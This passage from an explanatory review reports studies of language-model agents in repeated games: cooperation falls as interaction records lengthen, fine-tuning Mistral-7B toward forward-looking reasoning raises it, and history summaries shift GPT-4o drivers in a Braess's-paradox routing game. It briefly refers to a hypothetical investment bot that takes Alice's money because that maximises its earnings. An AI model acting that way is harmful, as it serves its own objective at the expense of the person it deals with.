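| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 11% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 13% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 29% | 45% |

Text length therefore can't be the main cause. But the test doesn't prove that the models reason badly, because it makes sense to cooperate more with a partner who seems to have cooperated 78 times.

The models' written reasoning helps show what goes wrong. With a two-round record, Gemma-3-12B responded to a defection in the Trust Game by switching to cooperation to try to break the pattern. In round 256 of a game with an 80-round record, it wrote that the other player always defected and that it would keep defecting too. But the other player was a copy of the same model, which could have been defecting for the same reason. Each copy treated the other's behaviour as fixed and didn't take into account that cooperating might end the deadlock.

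Across all the games, words about trust and mutual benefit became less common as the record grew, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. The models seem to have given less weight to the benefits of cooperation, rather than more weight to the risk of betrayal.

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B to think further ahead. They collected several models' reasoning from the Public Goods Game and selected 1,751 examples that focused on future rounds. With an 80-round record, cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game. It also rose in the three games not used in training, from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

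The training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their reasoning rather than their action, but 98% of reasoning in this style ended in cooperation. The names of the actions differ between games, so the model must have learned more than to repeat a single word. Still, a model that always cooperates would score just as well against copies of itself, and other players could exploit it.

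Removing the written reasoning also helped in some cases. With an 80-round record, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time in the Trust Game when it reasoned first, but 100% when it gave only its action. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, perhaps because listing old defections makes it easier to justify another one. However, they highlight the game with the largest effect for each model. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 53% with reasoning to 0% without it.

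Averaged over all 28 combinations, lengthening the record from two rounds to 80 lowered cooperation from 77% to 50% with reasoning and from 75% to 60% without it. Leaving out the reasoning avoids nearly half of the decline. However, many models without reasoning chose the same action almost every time, whether or not it was the cooperative one, so the smaller decline doesn't mean that they understand the game better.

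Better reasoning could help these models but not the investment bot, which takes Alice's money because it correctly calculates that this earns it the most. Its designer would have to remove the memory in a way Alice could verify, or change the bot's objective.

### The same history in a different form

If models reason badly from long records, presenting the same history differently might change what they do. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games*, tested this with 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies acted as drivers making the same journey, and each chose a route in each of 40 rounds.

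The first version has two routes, each with a cost per driver of 210 plus 10 for every driver on it. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and each driver's cost is 300. The second version adds a bridge connecting the fast part of one route to the fast part of the other. If the drivers are evenly split, the first one to use the bridge has a cost of only 190. But in equilibrium all 18 use it, and each driver's cost is 360. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey worse. Berker and colleagues compare it to the investment bot, whose memory also adds an option that leaves everyone worse off.

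Some drivers saw the full transcript, including all their own earlier reasoning, and others saw a summary. The summary still listed the outcome of every round, so the comparison tests the effect of how the history is presented rather than how much of it the drivers remember. Drivers also differed in whether they saw everyone's choices or only their own, and whether they saw their payoffs or their regret, which is how much more they could have earned on that round's best route.

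The table shows how many of the 18 drivers used the bridge on average. In an earlier experiment with people, about 15 did.

| What the drivers saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The summary brought drivers closer to equilibrium in every row, though only slightly when they saw their regret and only their own choices. It also helped in the version without the bridge, where about 40% of drivers took the less crowded route in a typical round, compared with only about 15% with full transcripts. These shares correspond to splits of roughly 11 to 7 and 15 to 3, with average costs per driver of about 304 and 340.

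In the two-route version, drivers also changed routes less often when they saw only their own choices. Showing everyone's choices adds no information for a perfect reasoner, because a driver who knows the cost formula and the number of drivers can use the payoff to work out how many took each route. It still changed what GPT-4o did, which supports the view that both the form of a record and the information in it affect these models' behavior.

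With the bridge, however, the drivers who saw summaries generally earned less. They realized sooner that the bridge was the better choice for each of them, so they ended up closer to the equilibrium in which everyone pays 360. As with the investment bot, everyone was worse off because the individual choices were better.
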